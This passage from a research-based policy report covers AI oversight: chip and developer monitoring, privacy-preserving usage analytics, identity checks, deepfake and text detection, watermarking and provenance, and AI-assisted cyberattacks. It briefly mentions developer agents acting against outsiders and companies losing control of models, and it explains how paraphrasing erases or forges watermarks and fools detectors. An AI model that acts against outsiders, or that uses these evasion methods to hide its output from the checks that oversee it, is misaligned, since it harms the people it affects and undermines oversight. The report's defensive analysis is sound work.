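of cases. That is 10% if *k* is 3 and 5% if *k* is 6, which matches Bostrom's estimate. By the same arithmetic, repression that doubled their number would add only 5% to 10%.

### Too much state or too little

A society can also have too little state power. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for society to restrain and one too weak to protect anyone. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work.

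AGI could produce what Bullock and colleagues call a "despotic Leviathan", a state that analyses everyone's data in real time and automates decisions that officials used to make. It could also produce an "absent Leviathan", if companies, criminals and other groups gain abilities that the state can't match and people stop relying on the state. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, agencies in which people keep meaningful control, and new ways for citizens to take part in government.

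The argument is theoretical, and since nobody can measure the corridor, nobody can use it to tell whether a particular policy goes too far. It is still a good reason not to reject all monitoring, because people whom the state fails to protect from AI-enabled crime may later vote for a much harsher government. Both failures can also happen together. A government might read its citizens' messages and still be unable to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, so whom it monitors matters a great deal.

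### Chips, developers and users

Computing hardware is the least personal thing to monitor. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days if each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40% of that capacity on useful work. A regulator could find that many chips from chip sales and electricity use without learning what anyone typed. In Europe, developers already have to report their largest training runs. Researchers have also proposed chips that record what kind of work they do. But a regulator can learn little from hardware records about how a model behaves, and running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

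Monitoring developers intrudes on their staff. For example, a log of every file an engineer opens could expose a whistleblower. But this monitoring affects a few thousand people who can learn the rules before they take the job, and it can reveal a lot. An inspector could use Anthropic's own systems to check the claim in The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, without reading any customer's messages.

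| What the overseer wants to know | Where to look | Individual users involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Is somebody training a very large model? | Chip sales, electricity use, data centres | No |
| Did the developer report its tests honestly? | Test records and staff interviews | No |
| Are the developer's own agents acting against outsiders, as in Philadelphia? | The developer's agent logs | No |
| What do people mostly use the model for? | Statistics about many conversations | Only as part of a total |
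| Is a customer preparing an attack? | That customer's requests | Yes |
| Is somebody misusing a downloaded open-weight model? | That person's own computer | Yes, and the developer can't help |

The first three questions cover most of what a public body needs in order to judge whether a model is safe to release or a company is losing control of it. Bostrom's argument is strongest for the last question. Once a dangerous model is on thousands of private computers, a state that wants to catch every misuse has to watch those computers. A state that doesn't watch them can still guard later steps, such as DNA orders, and make likely targets harder to damage. Strict oversight of a few developers before release can therefore partly replace surveillance of everyone afterwards.

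### Learning one fact without seeing the rest

When an overseer does need information about users, it rarely needs all of it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for systems that enforce rules about who can learn what, when, and what they may do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it. By contrast, someone who shows a driving licence to prove their age also reveals everything else on the card.

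Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts. For a program that searches chats for signs of an attack, they would be:

- **Input privacy:** whoever runs the program can't read the chats.
- **Output privacy:** nobody can work back from the result to the rest of a chat.
- **Input verification:** the chats are genuine and complete.
- **Output verification:** the program that ran is the one everybody agreed on.
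- **Flow governance:** nobody can change the rules alone.

Cryptography can provide some privacy during oversight. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer work on data it can't read, but even simple tasks require heavy computation. No technique can determine what the rules should be, so people still have to trust whoever sets them.

A partial version is already in commercial use. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across several interactions without keeping the customer's content. According to Axios, OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal. Customers have to trust OpenAI not to widen that definition. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* now generally requires the system for customers who want both zero retention and the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber.

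### Statistics about millions of chats

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for studying conversations in bulk. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few accounts. A model then describes each remaining group, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on almost 20,000 invented chats, the tool reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

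When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Used this way, Clio exposed a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio also showed that Anthropic's misuse filters were wrongly flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

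Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, can also help outsiders oversee the company. In spring 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each used it to study about 250,000 conversations, and saw only the totals. Stanford's team found that in over half of its conversations, people gave the model tasks with serious consequences. Anthropic (2026) promised not to block inconvenient findings, but acknowledged that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals.

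The privacy protection may also be weaker than it looks. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, filled with real public chats and invented medical ones. They recovered a patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases when they knew only the patient's age, gender and one symptom. They succeeded less often when the collection of chats was larger. Auditors from Imperial College London could not identify any users in the data from Anthropic's 2026 pilot, but Annamalai and colleagues think the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

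One of them, Peter Kairouz, also helped develop Google's alternative, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, introduced. It uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on a model noticing private details. In its simplest form, for any two collections *D* and *D′* that differ by one conversation, and for any published result,

P(result from *D*) ≤ e^ε × P(result from *D′*)

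A smaller ε means more privacy. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. Since e^0.04 is about 1.04, adding or removing one conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely.

The guarantee also protects an attacker's conversation, so the method can't be used to catch an individual, but it can show an overseer how people in general use a model. Google still holds the original conversations, though, and outsiders have to trust that it ran the program as described.

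### Proofs and credentials

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without saying which is red. Her friend hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the balls were identical, Ana could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

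Digital versions use numbers instead of balls. A phone can prove that its owner's signed identity document gives an age over 18, without revealing the owner's name or birth date. The cryptocurrency Zcash uses such proofs to hide the details of payments. A developer could in principle prove that a particular model produced an answer while keeping the weights secret, but for frontier models this is still only a proposal because it requires so much extra computing. These proofs also can't show that the original data is right, so a proof of age would still be valid if an official had signed a false birth date.

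Personhood credentials apply the idea to accounts. An issuer, perhaps a government office, gives a credential to anyone it confirms is a real person who doesn't already have one. The person's phone then proves to a website that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so it can ban someone permanently, but websites can't use the pseudonyms to link that person's accounts across sites. Most designs are still proposals, though the company behind World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, already issues something similar after scanning people's irises.

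Such credentials would make it harder for one spammer to run a thousand accounts. They would not show whether a holder intends harm, because a terrorist could qualify for one too. Everyone has to trust the issuer not to give credentials to fake people or deny them to real ones, and holders can still sell their credentials or lend them to an AI agent.

### Showing a passport to use a hacking model

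Identity checks for models with strong cyber abilities currently reveal much more than one fact about the applicant. OpenAI's Daybreak programme reduces some refusals for approved security workers. According to OpenAI, individuals need a paid account, a physical security key and an identity check. Biometric Update says the identity check covers a government ID, bank-style checks, and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. OpenAI may also ask what defensive work applicants want to do, and it doesn't grant zero data retention by default. Together, these records can connect a person's name and employer to the software flaws they are studying.

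There are good reasons for some of this. A thief who steals a password can't use the account without the physical key, and OpenAI can trace misuse to a person. But a spy with a genuine passport and a job at a security firm might well pass the checks.

Anthropic asks some users for a physical ID and sometimes a live selfie. Persona, which also runs OpenAI's identity checks, collects and holds the images. Anthropic promises in *Identity verification on Claude* not to train models on them, but it can view the records, for example during an appeal, and will disclose them when the law requires it. The system also makes a template of the user's facial geometry, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

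Several parties could misuse these records. A foreign intelligence service that broke into Persona could learn who looks for software flaws and get images of their faces, which they can't change. Courts can also demand data, and OpenAI accepts subpoenas even in civil cases. DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies* reported an allegation, based on publicly accessible code, that Persona sends customer data to the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The code doesn't prove that any data was sent.

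A developer could also use the checks to shut out a critic or competitor. When someone fails OpenAI's checks, its support staff can't explain them or overturn the decision. People can also lose access by mistake. A fault in OpenAI's verification process led it to remove some Daybreak users' access and make them apply again.

Under a less revealing system, a professional body could check security workers and issue credentials, so that OpenAI would learn only that an applicant was qualified and not banned. A separate organisation could hold the applicant's name and release it only on a judge's order. Anthropic's current rules, by contrast, exclude mobile driving licences, which can be designed to reveal one fact at a time.

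Users would have to trust the professional body and the holder of the names not to collude. They would also need the developer to delete their conversations quickly. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified two thirds of the Hacker News users it was tested on from what they had written, and a security worker's requests may reveal just as much.

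## Can people and institutions tell synthetic content from real?

A personhood credential can show that a real person holds an account, but not whether the video that person posts is real. Synthetic content is text, images, sound or video that AI made or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic content that imitates a real person or event, usually to deceive. When a convincing forgery took skill and time, voters, judges and accountants could mostly trust what they saw and heard.

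### Looking and listening

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. According to the preprint, *As good as chance*, people were right 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did slightly better with sound (62%) and video (57%) than with images (53%) and text (52%), but none of these results differed reliably from guessing.

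Many of those deepfakes came from generators that are now obsolete, and fakes from newer generators are harder to spot. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (*DF26*, 2026) showed short silent clips of people speaking to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes from seven recent video generators. In two other collections, where most fakes were made by swapping faces or altering lips, they recognised 74.5% and 69.8%. They called 24% of the real clips fake, and 25% of the clips that a generator called LTX 2.3 had made by animating a still photograph, so they could not tell these fakes from real footage.

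Advice about how to spot synthetic content soon goes out of date. In a test by Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026, *Synthetic Realities*), 87 untrained viewers recognised 79% of animated photographs as synthetic, but only 43% of videos made from a written description. In DF26, animated photographs were harder to recognise than videos made from text for two of the three generators that produced both. A viewer who had learned from the first test that animated photographs look wrong would have done badly on the second.

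People also struggle to recognize cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time.

Practice can help a lot with text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) asked five people who often wrote with AI to judge 300 articles. The group's majority vote was wrong about only one, even though some of the AI articles had been through paraphrasing tools. However, the models that wrote those articles date from 2024, and few people have that much practice. Training has a weaker record with other media. In the studies that Diel and colleagues pooled, methods such as AI assistance and training with feedback raised accuracy to 65%, and the review *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* found mixed results.

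People can become more suspicious of media without getting better at judging it. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied a Reddit forum whose members discuss whether pictures and videos are real. The forum was right about 72.3% of 285 posts with a known answer. It called 55 real items AI-made and missed 24 AI-made ones. Over a year, the odds that it would call a real item AI-made rose by about 16% a month. Most members argued from visual details such as lighting or hands, and only about 4% of their explanations involved tracing the item to its source.

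### Why detectors fail on new generators

A detector is software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. To build one, engineers collect thousands of real and synthetic items, label them, and adjust a neural network until its scores separate the two groups. The network learns whatever traces distinguish them, such as a faint edge around a swapped face. A new generator may leave traces that the network has not learned.

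Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had come across in 2024. Social media users and users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, had flagged all of it as possibly AI-made. The collection held 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Open-source detectors had scored close to 1 on their original tests, measured by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On this collection, their AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. One video detector, GenConViT, fell from 0.96 to 0.63.

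Commercial detectors did better, and the best ones correctly classified 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. Background music, which a forger can add in seconds, cut the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18%.

The test was harder than everyday use because people mostly submit items they can't judge themselves. But those are the items newsrooms and courts want a detector for.

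Retraining a detector on newer fakes can help, but the result depends on which fakes are used. The nine detectors in DF26 were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, and their AUCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.70. Shykula and colleagues retrained one of the best on clips from a single new generator. Its AUC on Google's Veo 3.1, which was not in its training data, rose from 0.77 to 0.96. When they used clips from a different generator, its average AUC fell. A company that sells detectors therefore has to keep collecting new fakes, and its customers can't assume that last year's accuracy still holds.

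Detectors and people often fail on different items. Several detectors did fairly well on the animated photographs from LTX 2.3 that fooled nearly everyone. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, found something similar with photographs of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. Their 136 participants were right 64.8% of the time, and did no better than chance on images from the two best generators. Four general-purpose AI models never labeled a real photograph as fake, but they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from the generator that was hardest to detect. The four models made similar mistakes, but the people's mistakes had little to do with the models', so using both catches more fakes than either alone.

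### Text, and a limit on every detector

English text is the main exception. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detection on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the general-purpose frontier models did just as well.

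In May 2026, people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. The prize's organisers cleared the author. Desai and colleagues think *Granta* was only a few months too early in relying on a model for this. Models can sometimes identify a text's author too. Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers, so an office that uses a model to check whether AI wrote an anonymous complaint may learn who sent it.

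These results seem to contradict a well-known mathematical argument by Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*. They compare the probabilities with which people and a model produce each possible text. Let *d* be the total variation distance between the two, which is 0 if people and the model produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. Then for any detector, however clever,

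AUC ≤ 1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2

The best possible AUC is 0.995 when *d* is 0.9 but only 0.68 when *d* is 0.2, which is too low to justify an accusation.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish how large *d* is. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better models would imitate people more closely, and found some evidence for this in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Today's models get much of their style from further training to give answers that raters like, which may be why their writing is recognisable. The results from December 2026 show that *d* is still large for ordinary AI prose, though it could shrink if developers tried to reduce it.

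Detection may still be possible when *d* is small if there is enough text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) showed that each additional sample makes the two sources easier to separate, much as a coin's slight bias becomes clear after enough tosses. This helps a platform judging an account with 500 posts, but not a teacher with one short essay.

Someone who wants to avoid detection can also have software rewrite the text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the average score from Pangram, a text detector, fell to 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 after texts were run through a commercial rewriting tool. Text detectors therefore catch people who paste in what a chatbot wrote, but not those who first run it through such a tool.

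A school also has to decide which uses of AI it wants to detect, since having a chatbot correct an essay's commas is quite different from having it write the essay. In one of the collections that Desai and colleagues used, text counted as AI prose even after the lightest AI edit, which changed about 2% of the words.

### When fakes are rare

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are synthetic. Its detector catches 95% of the synthetic items and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It therefore flags 95 synthetic items and 495 real ones, so about 84% of the 590 flagged items are real.

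False alarms are the main problem here. Desai and colleagues found a detection rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of 0.01% for Gemini. At those rates, the platform would flag 97 fakes and about one real item. Nobody has reported a false alarm rate that low for video.

The first detector is much more useful when more of the items it checks are fake. If half of the 10,000 items were fake, 95% of its flags would be correct. A fact-checker who runs it only on videos that already look doubtful will therefore get better results than a platform that runs it on everything. Even so, a flag from a video detector is a reason to investigate, not proof that the video is fake.

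### How a text watermark works

Instead of searching for accidental traces, a developer can leave a deliberate one. A watermark is a statistical or hidden signal that the generator puts into content when making it, so that software can recognise it later. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme for text:

1. Before the model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word), the software feeds the previous token into a random number generator.
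2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model prefers them when several words would do.
4. A detector that knows the rule recreates the lists and counts the green tokens.

A writer who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens only as often as chance predicts. If *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* the number of all tokens and *g* the share of the vocabulary on the green list, the detector calculates

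*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*))

which says how many standard deviations the count lies above what chance would give. Take a text of 200 tokens with a green share of 0.25. Chance predicts 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the text has 110, *z* is 9.8. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which an unmarked text passes about three times in 100,000.

If someone paraphrases the text and only 65 green tokens are left, *z* is 2.4 and the detector misses the watermark. With the same proportion of green tokens, *z* grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a paraphrase three times as long would score 4.2. The follow-up study *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) examines, among other things, how many earlier tokens should determine the lists. Using more of them makes the rule harder to guess, but changing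 one word then disturbs the lists for several words after it.

The scheme works poorly on predictable text. After "Barack", the next word is nearly always "Obama", whichever list it is on. Quotations and much computer code are also predictable, so a watermark can't show who wrote them.

### Erasing and forging a watermark

Sadasivan and colleagues attacked this watermark by having another model paraphrase the text several times in a row. At a 1% false alarm rate, detection fell from 99.3% to 9.7% for passages of about 300 tokens. They also showed that an attacker can learn the green words by querying the model many times, and then write something vile that the detector attributes to the model. This would embarrass the model's developer and might mislead the police.

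Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024) that no watermark can withstand a patient attacker. The attacker makes small random changes, for instance by having a weaker model rewrite one sentence at a time, and undoes any that make the text worse. After enough changes, the text is nearly a random pick from all the good answers to the original request, and a random good answer sets off the detector only as often as unmarked text does. The attacker doesn't need the watermark's secret key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

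The proof rests on two assumptions. The attacker must be able to tell whether a change has made the text worse, and a series of small changes must be able to turn one good answer into most of the others. Both are plausible for a school essay or a fake news story. The first is less plausible for a long technical report, because someone who needs a frontier model to write one may not notice when a rewrite makes it worse.

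The argument also shows only that a determined attacker can remove a watermark. Many people who pass off synthetic content as real won't bother, so watermarks still make a good deal of it detectable.

### SynthID and the models that leave no mark

The most widely used system for marking synthetic content is Google DeepMind's SynthID, which works on images, video, audio and text. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes the mark as a signal that people can't perceive but a matching detector can recover, even after someone has cropped, compressed or screenshotted the file.

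Since 7 October 2026, anyone has been able to upload a picture, video or audio file to Google's detector. Before that, most people had to use Gemini or OpenAI's website. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the detector finds marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and that Apple is due to follow. A mark is very strong evidence that AI made or edited the file, but a missing mark is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the file may come from another company's generator.

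Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google doesn't allow bulk queries to the public detector. This makes it harder for forgers to try thousands of altered copies until one passes, but it also means a small platform can't use the detector to screen everything its users upload.

Open-weight models are a bigger gap. Whoever runs such a model controls the software around it and can usually delete the step that adds the watermark. Developers can try to train a watermark into the weights, but further training by a user may weaken or remove it. LTX 2.3 is an open model, and people in DF26 could not tell its animated photographs from real footage. It made each clip in about three minutes on a single high-end chip.

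### Signed records

A camera maker or news agency can also help people identify real content by attaching a provenance record to a file. This record is signed data showing where the file came from and how it was edited. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021.

When a C2PA camera takes a picture, it records facts such as the time and the device. It also calculates a fingerprint of the image, the same kind that auditors use to check whether a model's weights have changed. It then signs the facts and the fingerprint with a private key. If an editor later crops the picture, the editing software adds a new signed entry that refers to the old one. A reader's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signatures and whether a recognised authority vouches for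 the keys.

A valid record proves that the holder of a certain key signed this statement about this file and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the scene is real. Somebody can point a signing camera at a screen showing a deepfake. In 2025 Nikon had to revoke its certificates after a photographer found that a multiple-exposure function could make one of its cameras sign an image the camera had not taken.

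The records also get lost. Many platforms strip metadata from uploads, partly to save space and partly because it can reveal where a user lives. A screenshot removes it too. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* posted an AI-made video with a C2PA record on eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and only in a description they had to open.

If a watermark contains an identification number, software can use it to look up a stored copy of the record after a platform has deleted the attached one. The two methods work better together than alone because the watermark survives the upload and the record holds the details.

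A missing provenance record does not show that a picture is fake. Most genuine photographs have no record because they come from older phones or passed through an app that removed it. Someone filming police violence may also turn the feature off for their own safety. If courts and newsrooms began to treat unsigned pictures as suspect, they would mostly disbelieve people who have cheap phones or good reason to stay anonymous.

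### Labelling laws in December 2026

Several large jurisdictions now require companies to mark synthetic content.

| Place | Start | Makers of AI generators | Platforms and publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2026 | Mark output so that software can recognise it | Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must say so |
| California | August 2026, after a delay from January | Put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer visible ones and provide a free detector | From January 2027, large platforms must show provenance data and not strip it |
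| China | September 2025 | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data | Platforms must look for hidden labels and warn users |
| India | February 2026 | Add a visible label and lasting identifying data | Large platforms must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and check their answers |

Article 50 of the AI Act sets out the European duties. Constantin (2026) explained in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that they bind both the companies that make generators and those that use them. The Article also covers AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The maximum fine is the same as for makers of general-purpose models.

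The table simplifies the start date. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December 2026 for the duties. That date probably reflects a four-month grace period for generators already on the market in August, which the EU agreed as part of wider changes to the Act. If so, the marking rule has applied to most popular generators for only a few days, and it is too early to say whether it works.

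The Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, according to Punto Informatico's *AI Act*. Under an early draft from December 2025, companies would combine several kinds of mark because no single kind is reliable enough.

China's rules place the most duties on platforms. A platform that finds no hidden label but sees other signs of AI must still tell users that the content may be synthetic. The rules also forbid people from maliciously removing labels. But a Chinese company can provide output without a visible label if a user asks for it and the company keeps a record of the request for at least six months. A film studio can therefore avoid having a caption in every scene, while the authorities still have a record of who asked.

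Regulators can enforce all these laws only against companies they can find. California has tried to close part of this gap. From 2027, sites that host generators may not knowingly offer one that doesn't mark its output. A user who has already downloaded an open-weight model can still remove the mark.

Supporters of labeling can fairly answer that most synthetic content comes from popular tools, and that people usually make it without meaning to deceive. Labeling that content prevents a lot of confusion and lets fact-checkers concentrate on the rest. But labels may also mislead readers about content that has none. In a 2020 study of false headlines, Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some of them made people more willing to believe the others. If readers get used to labels on AI content, an unlabeled deepfake may look more genuine to them.

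### The liar's dividend

Politicians already try to dismiss real pictures as fakes. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of the crowd greeting Kamala Harris at an airport near Detroit was made with AI. Reporters could quickly show that he was wrong because many people there had taken their own pictures, but a secret recording with only one source is much harder to defend against such a claim.

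In *The Liar's Dividend*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can keep support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they presented real political scandals and varied how the politician responded. Politicians who did this kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing when people had read about the scandal, but the false claim had little or no effect when people had seen it on video.

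The finding that politicians gained nothing by denying a video was reassuring, but the researchers collected their data before convincing video generators were widely available. People trusted video then because they thought it was hard to fake. The volunteers in DF26 called a quarter of real clips fake, and the Reddit forum grew more suspicious of real pictures month by month. Denying a video probably works better now, but confirming that would require repeating the experiments.

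Detectors don't stop a politician from dismissing a real recording as fake. The politician can reply that the detector is wrong, which is often reasonable for video. Signed records help more because they let the person who made a recording show that nobody has altered it, but a whistleblower may not be able to use one without revealing their identity.

### Calling back before paying

Institutions can avoid many of these difficulties by not relying on how a message looks or sounds. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the finance director and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers worth about $25 million.

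A call-back rule would probably have stopped this. Before paying a new account, the employee calls the person who asked for the payment, using a number the company already has on file, not one from the message. A second employee then approves the transfer. The rule works as well against a perfect deepfake as against a bad one, because it doesn't depend on spotting the fake. It also lets employees refuse an urgent order from the boss without seeming disobedient.

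Checking payment changes by phone costs little. Suppose a company gets 10,000 requests a year to change a supplier's bank details, and five of them are fraudulent, with an average loss of $100,000. If each call takes five minutes and costs $5, the company spends $50,000 a year on calls. Stopping just one of the five frauds would save an average of $100,000, twice what the calls cost.

People can also use a shared secret to check quickly who is calling. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive got a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive. The executive asked the caller which book he had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Families can agree on a code word for this purpose.

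None of this helps if the criminal has taken over the real phone number or has an accomplice in the accounts department. Staff also skip the call when they are busy, so banks and payment software should require it for large transfers.

### Asking who took the picture

Courts have never accepted photographs without some supporting evidence. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever presents a recording must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they say it is. Often a witness testifies that the picture shows the scene as they remember it. The other side can question the witness, who commits perjury if they lie.

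The bar for admitting a recording as evidence is low, and it offers the least protection when the witness vouching for the recording forged it. Tan and colleagues cite a Californian case in which a party submitted an AI-made video of a real witness. The court rejected the video and penalised those responsible, but a court may not notice a better fake. Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to take reasonable care to check that their evidence is authentic. The committee that advises on the federal rules of evidence has drafted a test for suspected deepfakes but held it in reserve. Under the draft, a party who calls a recording fake would first need some evidence that it is. The party presenting the recording would then have to show that it was more likely real than not.

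Requiring a party to offer evidence of fakery before disputing an item is a sensible answer to the liar's dividend. Otherwise a rich defendant could dispute every photograph and make a poorer opponent pay for an expert each time. But a defendant faced with a perfect fake may have no evidence except their own word. A judge can reduce this problem by ordering the other side to hand over the original file and the device said to have recorded it.

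Forensic analysis is too expensive for small disputes. A shop that receives a customer's photograph of a broken vase can instead ask for the vase back, or ask the customer to film it from several angles while following instructions. Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained reviewers, AI screening and provenance records, and treating all pictures as open to challenge.

### Checking before an election

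Election officials and journalists have less time. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording spread in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss buying votes. A legal ban on campaign coverage left the media little chance to debunk it.

A verification desk gives people one place to send material they suspect is synthetic. In India, fact-checkers set up the Deepfakes Analysis Unit before the 2024 election and let the public submit recordings through WhatsApp. Staff at a good desk look for the earliest copy, ask the supposed speaker and others who were present about it, and compare the recording with the speaker's schedule and other footage of the event. They also run detectors, but treat the results as one piece of evidence among several. They then publish their findings and methods, even when they can't tell whether the recording is real.

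The evidence favours tracing an item to its source over examining the item more closely. The Deepfake-Eval-2024 labellers began by finding each item's source and checking whether it was trustworthy. When a second person checked a sample, the two agreed more than 90% of the time, and no commercial detector was right that often. Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, and the labellers left out items they couldn't settle. But tracing sources still works when better generators come out.

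Ordinary readers can learn a simple way to check sources, which teachers call lateral reading. They open other tabs to find out who published a page or picture and whether anyone reliable confirms it, rather than studying it for clues. In a study of 499 American high-school students, Wineburg and colleagues (2022) found that six lessons made the students better at judging online sources. Lessons like these will probably stay useful for longer than lessons on spotting flaws in AI-generated images, such as extra fingers.

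A verification desk is limited mainly by how fast it can work. A false recording can reach a million phones while the desk is still trying to contact the candidate. Desks should therefore agree beforehand with platforms, broadcasters and parties on whom to call at night and what to say while a check is under way. The desk also has to be independent of the government, because a ruling party that decides which recordings are fake can dismiss a real one.

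## Can cyber defence keep up with AI-enabled attacks?

A call-back rule stops a criminal who imitates the finance director, but not one who breaks into the company's computers. An intruder usually needs either an exposed login or a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker misuse software. Software makers fix vulnerabilities with updates called patches. AI makes it quicker to find, exploit and repair flaws, so a lot depends on whether attackers or defenders use it first and how long patches take to reach ordinary machines.

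### What AI changes

Breaking into a network used to take skilled people, who were scarce and could work on only a few targets at a time. AI agents reduce the need for skilled people and let attackers work on more targets at once. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects hostile states and criminals to keep the same goals but pursue them faster and on a larger scale (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). The NCSC also thinks AI tools are highly likely to let a wider range of states and private groups break into networks.

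On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining software written for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, but an AI agent costs little to run and can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. These agents are noisy, so a company that monitors its network can often spot them, though later versions may be stealthier. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

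It is hard to tell how large the rise is. The Straits Times reported that Burnham told MPs there were more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That count depends on how investigators recognise AI's involvement, and they were probably looking harder in November than in May. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that in early November experts had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the large number of newly discovered flaws. Criminals may also have used AI for some attacks that they would otherwise have carried out by hand.

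### From an espionage campaign to Zero Energy

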